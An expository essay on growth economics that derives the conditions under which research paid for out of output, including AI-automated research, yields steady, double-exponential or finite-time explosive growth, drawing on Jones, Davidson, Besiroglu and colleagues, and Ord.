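# Accumulable Research Inputs and the Threshold for Explosive Growth under Automated Research

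## Research effort, returns to research and balanced growth

Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, a pace Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, describes as relatively stable. In growth theory, the long-run part of that rise comes from ideas: new products, methods and designs that let the same people and machines produce more. So far people have supplied the ideas. If machines did the research instead, would growth speed up permanently or only for a while?

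Research gets harder as knowledge advances, which slows growth. But an economy can use its output to build more machines, which it cannot do with scientists, so higher output can fund more research, which raises output again. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that growth becomes explosive once the combined strength of such feedback loops overcomes the diminishing returns. This threshold depends on a few quantities that growth economists defined well before anyone was modelling automated research.

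### Output and ideas

The usual description of an economy's output is

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and L is labour. The exponent α is the share of income that goes to capital; at α = 0.4, labour receives the other 0.6. A covers whatever raises output without extra capital or labour. Economists measure it as total factor productivity (TFP), output per combined unit of capital and labour, and treat it as the level of technology.

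Unlike the other two inputs, technology can be used by any number of people at once. A second chip factory needs its own building and workers, but it can use the same chip design as the first. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) builds the theory of idea-driven growth on this property, which economists call nonrivalry. Doubling K and L doubles output, since this creates a second copy of the economy. Doubling A as well quadruples output. Returns to all the inputs together are therefore increasing, and any possibility of accelerating growth comes from these increasing returns.

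Ideas need a production function too. The common form is

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

where R is research input, for now mostly the number of researchers. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, g_A = R^λ · A^(−β), which is easier to read: more research raises the growth rate, and a higher level of technology lowers it.

The parameter λ measures how well research runs in parallel. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice the progress. At λ = 0.5, doubling progress takes four times as many researchers, because some of them duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. Treating λ as a constant assumes that the hundredth doubling of the research workforce helps as much as the first. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* disputes this assumption.

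The parameter β measures how fast research gets harder. At β = 1, each doubling of technology halves the growth rate that the same number of researchers produce. Many papers write φ for 1−β. If φ is positive (β below 1), past discoveries help researchers make the next one, an effect that Jones's 2004 chapter calls standing on shoulders. If φ is negative (β above 1), past discoveries make the next one harder, because the easiest ones have already been made. When β is between 0 and 1, a one-percent improvement still gets harder as technology advances, because one percent of a larger stock is a larger step.

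If λ = 0.5 and β = 1, then once technology has doubled, R^0.5 must also double to keep up the old growth rate, which takes four times as many researchers. The ratio r = λ/β, here 0.5, is the percentage by which a sustained 1 percent rise in research input eventually raises technology. For the whole US economy, Jones's 2021 paper gives a rough β of 3 if λ is 1, so r is about a third, though estimates for single technologies differ widely from that.

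### Why growth with human researchers settles down

Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, drew the consequence for the long run. It takes three lines:

1. g_A = R^λ · A^(−β)
2. For g_A to stay constant, R^λ must grow exactly as fast as A^β, so λ · g_R = β · g_A
3. Hence g_A = (λ/β) · g_R = r · g_R

Technology grows at r times the growth rate of the number of researchers. If a fixed share of the population does research, the number of researchers grows at the population growth rate n, so g_A = r · n. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth because research inside the model produces the technology, but the long-run growth rate depends on population growth, which is set outside the model.

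On the long-run path, capital grows as fast as output, so the production function implies that output per person grows at g_A/(1−α). With r = 0.5, α = 0.4 and a population growing by 1 percent a year, technology grows by 0.5 percent and output per person by about 0.8 percent.

The balanced growth path is also stable. The growth rate g_A changes at the proportional rate λ · g_R − β · g_A. When technology grows faster than r · g_R, diminishing returns outweigh the arrival of new researchers and growth slows; when it grows more slowly than that, growth speeds up. The speed of this adjustment depends on β as well as on the ratio r. Jones (2021) calculates that if technology grows at 2 percent and its long-run rate is 1 percent, growth closes half the gap in 14 years if β is 3, and in 203 years if β is 0.2.

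A one-off increase in research therefore does not change long-run growth. Suppose a government doubles the share of people doing research. Growth jumps, then fades back to r · n, and technology ends up higher than it would have been by a factor of 2^r, or about 1.4 at r = 0.5. Similarly, adding a hundred artificial researchers for every human one would eventually make the level of technology ten times higher at r = 0.5. But if the number of artificial researchers then grew no faster than the human population, growth would return to its old rate. A permanent increase in growth requires the research input to grow permanently faster, and growth can accelerate without limit only if better technology itself increases the research input.

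Jones (1998), in *Growth*, points out that the model has no sustained exponential growth without population growth. Technology still improves, but by a smaller percentage each year. In a 2022 article that Jones summarises on his web page, *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, living standards stagnate as the population shrinks. He notes there that women in rich countries already have fewer than two children on average. In this theory, the alternative to automated research is a slowdown, so steady 2 percent growth is not the obvious baseline.

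### Does the account fit the record?

Jones wrote the 1995 paper to challenge earlier models, including Paul Romer's from 1990, in which β is zero. In these models, research never gets harder and the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers. But over the twentieth century, US research effort multiplied while TFP growth stayed flat or declined, which is hard to reconcile with β = 0 and is what a positive β predicts.

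US growth of 2 percent a year, with population growth of around 1 percent, is also awkward for the semi-endogenous account, in which long-run growth comes from population growth. Jones (2021) answers that most of the growth since 1950 was transitional. Of the 2 points a year, he attributes about 0.5 to longer schooling, 0.2 to a larger share of people in work, 0.3 to a better allocation of talent and resources, 0.7 to a rising share of people in research, and only 0.3 to population growth. All but the last have a ceiling, since schooling cannot exceed a lifetime and researchers cannot exceed the whole workforce. The split between the last two depends on assumed values. Jones sets the overall returns to one third and labour force growth to 1 percent, then attributes the rest of the contribution of ideas to the rising share of people in research. He calls the exercise a back-of-the-envelope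 one.

Other economists have tried to model steady growth without population growth. In a family of models from the late 1990s, a larger population creates proportionally more product lines, so the number of researchers per product and the growth rate both stay constant. Jones's 1998 paper shows that this result requires exact proportionality. If product lines multiply slightly more slowly than people, growth again rises with the size of the economy; if they multiply slightly faster, long-run growth again depends on population growth. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes other models of this kind, in which each innovation wipes out the profits from the one before, so a faster stream of inventions would leave inventors no time to earn anything. Automating research might then fail to raise growth at all.

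This disagreement matters more for predicting the effects of automated research than for explaining past growth, since either theory can be made to produce steady growth with a growing research workforce. Davidson's 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, assigns about 75 percent probability to population growth being the ultimate explanation of recent steady growth. That seems fair, because the rival models need a coincidence and Jones's 2021 survey of individual industries and products finds research getting harder practically everywhere. The evidence is not overwhelming, though, and most results about a threshold for explosive growth assume that the semi-endogenous theory is right.

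### Inputs that output can buy

The derivation above took the growth of research input, g_R, as given. Whether that is valid depends on the kind of input. Davidson calls an input X accumulable if more output Y leads to more of it, or formally, if dX/dt is an increasing function of Y. Capital is the standard example, with dK/dt = s · Y − δ · K, where s is the share of output that people invest and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. Computer chips are also accumulable. Human labour in a modern economy is not, since rising GDP does not lead people to have more children.

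When food is scarce, higher output supports a larger population because people have more children, or at least more of their children survive. According to Davidson, this created a feedback loop for most of history, in which more ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Capital, labour and technology were all accumulable, returns to the three together were increasing, and growth accelerated. In the data he uses, growth of gross world product (GWP, the output of the whole world) first exceeded 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400, and 3 percent shortly after 1900.

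From about 1880, fertility in the industrial countries fell even as incomes rose, a change historians call the demographic transition. Extra output now made people richer and better educated instead of more numerous, which ended the feedback loop between output and population. Capital and technology could still accumulate, but their joint returns were too weak to keep growth accelerating, and income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate since. AI could restore the loop. If AI systems can do what researchers and workers do, and output can buy AI systems, then the effective workforce becomes accumulable again.

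The best evidence for this history is the economist Michael Kremer's comparison, reported by Davidson, of five regions that had no contact with one another. Their levels of technology in 1500 rank in the same order as their populations in 10,000 BCE, as they should if people produce ideas. But five regions is a small sample, and Davidson concedes that Eurasia may have led for another reason, such as better plants and animals to domesticate. Estimates of ancient output are also very uncertain, and most papers on the very long run describe a single jump around the industrial revolution, whereas he sees a smooth acceleration. His colleague David Roodman fitted a model with the ideas loop to the data, and growth rose faster at that time than the model predicts. The claim about the present is better supported, because it requires only that population no longer responds to output as it used to,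 and fertility records since 1880 show that well enough.

### Kinds of growth, and two meanings of "explosive"

On a balanced growth path, every quantity in the model grows at its own constant rate, which may be zero. Growth at a constant rate is exponential, so output growing at 2 percent a year doubles about every 35 years.

Growth is double-exponential when the growth rate itself rises exponentially. Output becomes very large but stays finite at every date. Trammell and Korinek get this kind of growth in an economy where machines do all the work of production and their efficiency improves at a constant rate, so the stock of machines grows by a larger factor each year. Romer's model with a growing population also produces double-exponential growth, because its growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers.

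Hyperbolic growth is faster still. In this case dY/dt is proportional to Y^c, with c above 1, so the growth rate rises with the level of output. If c is 2, the growth rate doubles each time output does, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before and output reaches infinity on a definite date. Many economists mean this when they call growth explosive, and some call the date a singularity, but Jones's 1998 paper also applies "explosive" to the double-exponential case.

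Writers on AI often use "explosive growth" differently, to mean growth about ten times as fast as today's. Davidson sets the threshold at GWP growth of more than 30 percent a year. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses nearly the same threshold but requires GWP to exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a catastrophe does not count.

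An economy can be explosive in one sense without being explosive in the other. Erdil and Besiroglu work through a case in which technology does not improve and investment only adds AI workers and capital. If an AI system that does one worker's job costs about $15,000 and the economy saves at least a fifth of its output, growth settles at a steady rate above 30 percent a year, with no singularity. By contrast, the power law that Roodman fitted to world output reaches infinity in 2047, but for several thousand years the growth it describes was too slow for anyone alive to notice.

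## Research paid for out of output: the lab-equipment model

In the long run, an economy cannot keep increasing its number of scientists by spending more, but it can spend more of its output on research. Rivera-Batiz and Romer (1991) modelled this in *Economic Integration and Endogenous Growth*, which asks whether two similar rich economies would grow permanently faster once the trade barriers between them came down. They used two descriptions of research. In the first, which Romer had used in 1990, skilled people produce new designs, and every existing design makes them more productive. In the second, which they called the lab-equipment specification, research uses skilled labour, unskilled labour and capital goods (their examples include personal computers and oscilloscopes) in the same proportions as manufacturing, and existing knowledge does not help researchers.

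Research uses the same mix of inputs as the production of goods, so moving resources from one to the other always yields designs at the same rate. Each unit of goods the economy gives up yields B new designs, however many designs already exist, so devoting R units of output to research yields B·R designs.

Each design is for a new type of capital good. Any one type runs into diminishing returns, so the same amount of capital produces more when firms spread it over more types. If N is the number of designs and L lumps skilled and unskilled labour together, total output is

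K^α · (N·L)^(1−α)

which the economy divides among consumption, new capital and new designs. The exponents on K and N are α and 1−α, and they sum to 1. Doubling both therefore doubles output with the same workforce. Since output pays for both, an economy that reinvests a constant share of it grows at a constant rate, with no need for a growing population.

### The knife-edge

That sum is exactly 1 by construction, because a single parameter in the model sets both capital's share of output and the gain from adding one more type of capital good. There is no economic reason why the two should be linked. Martín-Herrán, writing about growth with non-renewable resources, repeats Robert Solow's 1994 objection to models of this kind, which is that growth is explosive if the returns to the inputs people can make are slightly increasing, and the economy stagnates if they are slightly diminishing. Economists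 call an assumption that must hold this exactly a knife-edge.

The model's second awkward feature is that its growth rate depends on the size of the economy, which Rivera-Batiz and Romer wanted for their argument about trade. The technology fixes the interest rate at a level proportional to L^(1−α), and households save more when the interest rate is higher. Merging two identical economies doubles L, which raises the interest rate by about half if labour's share is 0.6, and so permanently raises growth. Trade in goods alone has the same effect. But by the same reasoning, a growing population would raise the growth rate year after year. Rivera-Batiz and Romer held the workforce constant to keep the mathematics simple.

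They did not take their functional forms literally. They wrote that doubling research effort should yield less than double the designs, because researchers duplicate one another's work and coordinate badly. They also noted that growth rates had risen over history by much less than the model implied.

Total factor productivity in this model is A = N^(1−α), where N is the number of designs and α is capital's share. A sustained 1 percent rise in research spending eventually raises N by 1 percent and A by 1−α percent, so r, the returns to research, is exactly 1−α, or 0.6 when α is 0.4. Measured by A, ideas do get harder to find (β is about 1.7), but growth continues because the research budget keeps growing with output. This leaves open what happens at other values of r.

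### Letting ideas get harder to find

Suppose the economy spends a constant share s of its output on research, so R = s·Y, and technology follows the general idea production function, dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β), where λ and β can take any value. Goods production is Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α), investment out of output adds to capital, and the workforce grows at rate n. The long-run growth rate can be derived in five steps.

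1. With s constant, research input grows as fast as output: g_R = g_Y.
2. Steady growth of technology requires g_A = r · g_R, as it does with human researchers. Hence g_A = r · g_Y.
3. Steady growth of capital requires a constant ratio of output to capital, so g_K = g_Y.
4. The production function gives g_Y = g_A + α · g_Y + (1−α) · n, which rearranges to g_Y = g_A/(1−α) + n.
5. Substituting g_A = r · g_Y gives g_Y = n / (1 − r/(1−α)).

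The ratio x = r/(1−α) is the strength of the feedback loop. If output rises by 1 percent for some outside reason, the research budget also rises by 1 percent, technology eventually rises by r percent, and once capital has caught up, output rises by a further x percent. That rise pays for more research, so the total effect is 1 + x + x² + x³ + ..., which sums to 1/(1−x) as long as x is below 1. This sum is the growth multiplier, the factor by which the loop magnifies population growth. At x = 1 the sum has no limit, so the threshold is r = 1−α.

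If an economy's output doubles while its workforce stays fixed, its capital stock eventually doubles and its technology rises by a factor of 2^r, so it can produce 2^(α+r) times as much as before. When α + r is less than 1, this is not enough to sustain the doubling, and growth fades unless the workforce grows. When α + r is more than 1, the economy can produce more than double, and each round of growth finances a larger one. Since capital contributes α, ideas must contribute more than 1−α, the labour share, for growth to accelerate. In the Rivera-Batiz and Romer model, α + r is exactly 1.

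Suppose r is 0.32, close to the one third that Jones's figures imply for the whole US economy, and 1−α is 0.6. The loop strength is then 0.32/0.6, or about 0.53, and the multiplier is about 2.1. If population grows by 1 percent a year, output grows by 2.1 percent and technology by 0.7 percent. This growth is steady, and the loop would have to be almost twice as strong for it to become explosive.

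| Returns to research, r | Loop strength, r/0.6 | Output growth if population grows by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.17 | 1.2% |
| 0.32 | 0.53 | 2.1% |
| 0.45 | 0.75 | 4% |
| 0.55 | 0.92 | 12% |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | no steady rate |

The multiplier rises much faster at higher values of r. Raising r from 0.10 to 0.32 adds about one percentage point to growth, while raising it from 0.45 to 0.55 adds eight. Measurement error in r therefore matters fairly little if r is around 0.3 but a lot if it is around 0.5.

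Output growth of 2.1 percent means growth of 1.1 percent per person, about half the rate the United States has achieved. This shortfall does not confirm the model, but it is only weak evidence against it, because Jones attributes most postwar growth to changes that cannot continue indefinitely, such as longer schooling.

Neither the long-run growth rate nor the threshold depends on the research share s. Spending more on research raises the level of output, and the loop makes that effect larger. At r = 0.32, doubling s while keeping capital's investment share fixed eventually raises output to about 2.2 times what it would otherwise have been. Doubling the number of human researchers raises it by a factor of only about 1.4. In both cases growth then returns to its old rate.

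### Without population growth

Because the formula multiplies n, it gives no long-run growth when n = 0 at any r below the threshold. Paying for research out of output therefore does not by itself end the dependence on population growth. Day (2007), in *Essays in Population, R&D and Economic Growth*, looked for the general conditions under which growth could continue with a constant population. She wrote the steady state as a set of linear equations, one for each thing the economy accumulates, and found that positive balanced growth then requires the determinant of the coefficient matrix to be zero.

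The two equations above, (1−α) · g_Y − g_A = (1−α) · n and g_A − r · g_Y = 0, have determinant (1−α) − r, which is zero exactly at the threshold r = 1−α. By her condition, a constant population and steady positive growth can therefore occur together in this simple model only at that threshold.

Models with more accumulable inputs can meet the condition in other ways. Day's own lab-equipment example adds human capital, the knowledge and skill that individuals acquire, which is also produced from output. Ideas and human capital then build on each other, with increasing returns in research and decreasing returns in education, and the economy can grow without population growth. The total stock of ideas grows faster than any one person's knowledge, so individuals become relatively more ignorant over time, an outcome she calls creative ignorance. The parameters still have to satisfy an exact, knife-edge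 equality, but adding education changes which equality is required.

### Why labour inside the goods does not stop the loop

One might object that the goods a laboratory buys are partly the product of labour, which does not accumulate. An oscilloscope takes workers to make, so if labour limits research done by people, it would seem to limit research done with oscilloscopes as well.

It does limit it, which is why the loop is weaker than 1 when r is below 1−α. But labour enters the research budget in a different way. Spending a share s of output on research is equivalent to setting aside a share s of the economy's capital and of its workers, and having them produce research input with the same technology as everyone else:

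R = s · Y = A · (s·K)^α · (s·L)^(1−α)

The number of workers behind the research grows only at rate n, but each worker's output is multiplied by A. Better technology lets the same workers make more oscilloscopes, so research input rises even if the number of workers stays the same. When research input is simply a headcount, A does not multiply it.

In an economy without capital (α = 0), output is A·L and the loop has strength r, which is 0.32 in the example. With capital, the strength is 0.53. The additional 0.21 arises because a richer economy also builds more machines, some of which go into research.

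Groth (2014), in *The lab-equipment model*, a chapter of lecture notes, explains that leaving labour out of the research equation is a shorthand, and that the model takes its name from this omission. In a fuller description, every sector would have its own production function that includes labour, and these functions would differ only by a constant productivity factor. He says the results would be the same. He notes that the shorthand also assumes that laboratories do not learn from their own past work or from one another, and that no two pursue the same invention. These assumptions make the cost of an invention constant, and a general λ and β relax them.

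The lab-equipment model's most important assumption is that technology raises the productivity of research inputs as fast as it raises productivity in goods production. Whether an economy behaves like the model therefore depends on what research money buys. The assumption is reasonable for some research, since a biologist gains from cheaper sequencing machines, but less so when the budget goes mainly on salaries. Wages rise with technology, so a university that spends a constant share of national income on mathematicians employs a constant share of the population as mathematicians. Its budget grows at g_Y, but the number of people it employs grows at n.

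### Researchers and equipment together

Actual research uses both people and equipment. Suppose that research input is R = K_R^γ · L_R^(1−γ), where K_R is capital used in research, L_R is the number of researchers, and γ is capital's share. Capital grows at g_Y and researchers at n, so research input grows at γ · g_Y + (1−γ) · n. Repeating the earlier steps gives

g_Y = n · (1 + r(1−γ)/(1−α)) / (1 − rγ/(1−α))

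and the loop strength falls to rγ/(1−α). Researchers still contribute to growth, through the numerator, but only the capital part of research takes part in the loop. With γ = 1, all research runs on capital and the formula reduces to the lab-equipment result, since capital and the research budget both grow as fast as output.

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, find that capital takes between about 3 and 20 percent of research spending across US science and engineering fields. With an illustrative γ = 0.1 and r = 0.32, the loop strength is about 0.05, and output grows about 1.56 times as fast as population, against 1.53 times if research used no capital. So at its present share, research equipment hardly matters for long-run growth. Reaching the threshold with γ = 0.1 would take r = 6, far outside anything measured for the whole economy. At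 r = 0.32, more equipment alone could not reach it either, because even γ = 1 gives a loop strength of only 0.53.

The range of 3 to 20 percent comes from a US government survey of university research, in which equipment and software made up roughly 4 percent of direct spending overall, around 6 percent in science and engineering, and around 15 percent in physics. Corporate research may differ, but Besiroglu and colleagues also cite a study of Belgian firms that found a capital share under 15 percent. Estimating γ from spending shares assumes that laboratories pay for each input according to its contribution, and that the shares stay constant as equipment becomes cheaper.

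They mainly wanted to know whether AI raises γ. They collected published results on two computer-vision benchmarks, one for classifying images and one for locating objects, and used 136 experiments from papers published from 2012 to 2021. For each experiment, they measured the improvement over the models it built on and related it to the computing used and the team's skill, which a neural network estimated from the team's publication records. In the pooled data, a 1 percent increase in computing was associated with 0.15 to 0.18 percent faster progress, and a 1 percent increase in skill with 0.28 to 0.30 percent faster progress. These exponents imply that capital should take a little over a third of the budget. Separate estimates for the two tasks put its share between 29 and 44 percent.

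If all research became this capital-intensive, they calculate, US productivity growth would rise to between 2.1 and 2.4 percent a year, from an average of 1.2 percent since 1948. Their growth model is similar to the one above, but technology multiplies only labour instead of all inputs. The 1−α therefore drops out, and the loop strength is capital's exponent in research divided by β. They set β at 0.5, so growth stays steady as long as capital's exponent is below 0.5.

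The predicted doubling depends a good deal on Besiroglu and colleagues' choice to keep the exponent on researchers at 0.4, a value from earlier literature, and raise capital's exponent until its share matches the computer-vision estimate. This gives a capital exponent of 0.21 to 0.24 and a loop strength of 0.42 to 0.47. The exponents they measured give a loop strength of 0.29 to 0.35, and growth only about 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast as at a capital share of a tenth. Both versions are well short of explosive growth.

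It is hard to judge how well the two benchmarks represent research in general. Computer vision had plenty of labelled data, which probably made computing more productive there than in a field where each data point requires an experiment. Besiroglu and colleagues expect valuable fields to generate the data they need. They also find that, within the range of their data, computing and skill substitute for each other about as easily as their equation assumes. It seems safe to conclude that deep learning made research more capital-intensive in the fields it entered first, but a γ of a third for the whole economy is a conjecture.

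### Does the economy settle on its steady path?

The formulas above describe a path of constant growth, but an economy with such a path may never approach it. Suppose the shares of output going to research and to new capital are constant. The growth rate of technology then changes at the proportional rate λ · g_Y − β · g_A, and capital growth speeds up whenever output is growing faster than capital. After a small disturbance, these two adjustments return the economy to the steady path if and only if r is below 1−α, which is also the condition for the steady growth rate to be positive.

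Most of the literature lets forward-looking households choose how much to save, which makes the problem harder. A steady path is then usually a saddle path: for given stocks of capital and knowledge, one level of consumption leads towards it and other levels lead away. *The Dynamic Properties of Endogenous Growth Models* (Sedgley and Elmslie, 2013) studies two kinds of lab-equipment model in which research uses capital. When ideas get harder to find and long-run growth depends on population, the model has four equations, and their coefficients do not determine whether the steady state is stable. The versions with a knife-edge assumption reduce to three equations, and their steady state is always stable.

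The least plausible assumption therefore gives the best-behaved mathematics. *An Origin of Sustained Growth*, a set of course notes, derives the simplest case, a lab-equipment model without physical capital, in which the interest rate is constant and the economy is on its steady path from the start.

Theory alone allows instability in the more realistic models, but that does not make it likely at plausible parameter values. Gil, Almeida and Castro (2017), in *Rich transitional dynamics, physical capital, and technology intensity*, analyse a lab-equipment model with physical capital and two types of research, in which growth does not depend on the size of the economy. They derive sufficient conditions for a saddle path and consider them economically meaningful. *Growth Dynamics and Returns to Scale Bifurcation Analysis* reports a similar result for a different growth model. When returns to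 reproducible inputs are decreasing, every path that starts with positive amounts of them converges to the same steady state.

Convergence can be very slow, though. With constant spending shares, r = 0.32, λ = 1, population growth of 1 percent a year and capital that wears out at 5 percent a year, a small disturbance to growth takes about 80 years to shrink by half. With r = 0.55, the steady growth rate is 12 percent a year and the same process takes about a century. An economy with r = 0.55 that started from today's growth rate would see growth rise for generations, even though it stayed below the threshold for explosive growth.

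## What happens above the threshold: finite-time growth and its timing

When the feedback loop in the lab-equipment model has a strength of 1 or more, the formula for steady growth no longer applies. To see what the economy does instead, one has to follow it through time. The simplest equation for this is

dy/dt = g₀ · y · (y/y₀)^ε

where y is output, y₀ is its starting level and g₀ is its starting growth rate. The exponent ε measures the feedback: a 1 percent rise in output raises the growth rate by ε percent. At ε = 0, growth is exponential. For positive ε, the solution takes four steps.

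1. Let u = y/y₀, so that du/dt = g₀ · u^(1+ε).
2. Separate the variables: u^(−1−ε) du = g₀ dt.
3. Integrate from u = 1 at time 0: (1 − u^(−ε))/ε = g₀ · t.
4. Rearrange: y = y₀ · (1 − ε · g₀ · t)^(−1/ε).

Output becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at T = 1/(ε · g₀). Until then the growth rate is 1/(ε · (T − t)), so it depends only on ε and the time left until T.

| Starting growth | ε | Singularity after | Growth passes 30% a year after | Output by then, as a multiple of today's |
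|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1 | 500 years | 467 years | about 580 billion |
| 2% | 0.5 | 100 years | 93 years | 225 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 20 years | 13 years | 9 |

In each case the first doubling of the growth rate takes half the total time to the singularity. In the first case the rate climbs from 2 percent to 4 percent over 250 years. The date of the singularity is very sensitive to ε when ε is small. If the true value of ε is between 0.05 and 0.15, growth that starts at 2 percent reaches the singularity in 333 to 1,000 years.

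### Below, at and above 1

The explosion-condition value, EC, is the sum of the strengths of all the feedback loops in an economy. The lab-equipment model has a single loop, so its EC is r/(1−α), and models with several research sectors add more terms. To connect EC with ε, suppose that capital stays proportional to output and the workforce is constant. Output is then proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), and substituting this into the idea production function gives

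ε = λ − β · (1−α) = β · (1−α) · (EC − 1)

So ε has the same sign as EC − 1, and there are three regimes.

Below 1, ε is negative. The solution above still holds, but output grows as a power of time and its growth rate falls towards zero. With ε = −0.5 and a starting rate of 2 percent, growth falls to 1 percent after 100 years and to 0.5 percent after 300. A growing workforce prevents this decline and gives the steady rate derived earlier.

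At exactly 1, growth is exponential with a constant workforce and double-exponential with a growing one.

Above the threshold of 1, output grows hyperbolically and reaches infinity at a finite date. Population growth brings that date forward but is not required for the explosion.

The returns to research, r, determine whether growth explodes, but the timing also depends on λ, which is lower when researchers duplicate more of each other's work. With α = 0.4 and r = 0.75, EC is 1.25. If λ is 1, then β is 1.33, ε is 0.2, and an economy starting at 2 percent growth reaches its singularity after 250 years. If λ is 0.5, then β is 0.67, ε is 0.1, and it takes 500 years.

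### Capital and technology together

The assumption that capital stays proportional to output is a convenience. When growth accelerates, investment has to chase a moving target and capital falls behind. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat the two stocks separately in a model they call Example 3. In the notation used here, its equations are

dK/dt = s · A^σ · K^α · L^(1−α) − δ · K

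dA/dt = K^ξ · S^λ · A^(1−β)

The share of output invested, s, the workforce, L, and the number of human researchers, S, are all constant. The exponent σ allows technology to affect output more or less than one for one, and ξ is the exponent on capital in research. Their condition for a singularity is

(σ/(1−α)) · (ξ/β) > 1

The first factor is the percentage by which capital eventually rises when technology rises by 1 percent, and the second is the percentage by which technology eventually rises when capital rises by 1 percent. Their product is therefore the percentage by which a 1 percent rise in technology raises technology again after one pass around the loop. With σ = 1 and ξ = λ, the product reduces to r/(1−α), the lab-equipment result. If α, ξ and β are all one half, the product is 2σ, and growth explodes when σ is above one half.

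The condition is correct, but its original proof contained an error. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones, 2026) credits the economist Philip Trammell with finding the error and supplying a correct proof, but does not describe the error. Jones had long suspected that a neater proof existed, so in December 2025 he put the problem to the AI model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. He published its answer, which he calls elegant.

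The proof begins by replacing each stock with a power of itself, k = K^(1−α) and a = A^β. Each stock appears in its own growth equation raised to a power, which makes the system hard to handle, and these substitutions cancel that power. Differentiating k and a gives

dk/dt = c₁ · a^n − (1−α) · δ · k

da/dt = c₂ · k^m

with n = σ/β, m = ξ/(1−α) and two positive constants c₁ and c₂. The product m · n is exactly the loop strength. Depreciation has become a single linear term, and the proof sets it aside for the moment.

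Without that term, the published version differentiates the second equation again and integrates the result. Dividing the first equation by the second is quicker: it gives k^m dk = (c₁/c₂) · a^n da, which integrates to k^(m+1) proportional to a^(n+1), apart from a constant that stops mattering as a grows. Putting this back into the equation for a gives

da/dt ≈ C · a^η, with η = m(n+1)/(m+1)

This is the hyperbolic equation again. Its solution reaches infinity in finite time if η exceeds 1, which happens when m(n+1) > m+1, or equivalently m · n > 1.

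The note remarks, without proof, that a linear drag such as depreciation cannot stop feedback that grows faster than linearly. This is correct, and a short argument proves it. An exponent b that is larger than 1/m but smaller than both n and (n+1)/(m+1) exists exactly when m · n > 1. On the curve k = c · a^b, with c a small enough constant, new investment exceeds the sum of depreciation and the rise of the curve, so an economy that starts above the curve stays above it. Hence da/dt is always at least a constant times a^(b·m), and since b · m exceeds 1, a reaches infinity at a finite date. Faster depreciation makes c smaller and the date later.

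Keeping capital proportional to output therefore gives the right threshold but puts the singularity too early. Take σ = 1, α = 0.4, ξ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, so that the loop strength is 2. Under the shortcut, an economy whose technology is growing at 100 percent a year reaches the singularity in two years. In the full system, once growth is fast enough for depreciation to be negligible, it takes four. The full system takes longer because capital grows more slowly than output, so research gets less equipment than the shortcut assumes.

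### Could people stop saving?

All these calculations hold the saving share s constant. The threshold does not depend on s, so a low constant share only postpones the explosion. But a much richer population might save a shrinking share of its income, and the feedback loop depends on investment.

Trammell and Korinek consider this for their economy of fully automated production, where output is A · K and the interest rate equals A. They use the standard condition for a household that spreads its spending over time, which says that consumption grows at the rate

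(interest rate − ρ)/η_c

where ρ is the household's impatience and η_c measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If A grows at a steady rate, the interest rate rises exponentially, and so does the growth rate that households choose for their consumption. Consumption cannot keep accelerating unless output does, so households must be saving enough to let growth accelerate.

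The same reasoning extends to Example 3. Suppose saving fell just fast enough to hold growth constant. With a loop strength above 1, output would still grow faster than capital, so the return on capital would rise without limit. Households would then want their consumption to grow ever faster, which contradicts constant growth. This argument depends on η_c staying bounded. If η_c rises quickly enough with consumption, because people become satiated, falling saving can prevent explosive growth. Economists usually treat η_c as a constant, but nobody has observed people at the incomes explosive growth would produce.

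Automation would also change who does the saving. Trammell and Korinek cite work showing that people who live on wages currently save less than people who live on capital income, so a shift of income towards capital would raise saving. In other models they cite, retirees hold most of the capital and want to spend it soon, which would lower saving.

### How long one round of the loop takes

The equations so far assume that the loop runs continuously, with extra output immediately funding research that immediately raises output. But a new chip design takes time to develop, and a factory takes time to build. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues that these delays change the conclusion. He is mainly concerned with AI systems that improve their successors, but his mathematics applies to any feedback loop.

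He begins with the continuous case, dA/dt = f(A), where the time to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level upwards. For the power law above, that integral is 1/(ε · g₀). For f(A) = A · log(A) it is infinite, so technology grows double-exponentially but never reaches a singularity. A rising growth rate therefore does not by itself imply a singularity at a finite date. For example, a measure that grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, 30 percent in the third, and so on would follow e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date.

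Among continuous models, only a narrow class behaves like this. Discrete rounds make it the normal case. Let A_n be the level of technology after n rounds and T_n the time that round n takes, which Ord calls the generation time:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n), with elapsed time T_1 + T_2 + ... + T_n

Each round adds a finite amount, so technology can become infinite by a given date only if infinitely many rounds happen before then. Ord proves that a singularity occurs if and only if the generation times have a finite sum and A_n grows without bound. If each round takes a year, or even if round n takes 1/n years, there is no singularity, however much each round adds. If round n takes 1/n^1.01 years, there is a singularity even if the improvements shrink as 1/n.

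In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop that meets the condition. Suppose that AI researchers run on computers and their work doubles computer speed in two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and the infinite series of doublings takes four years in total.

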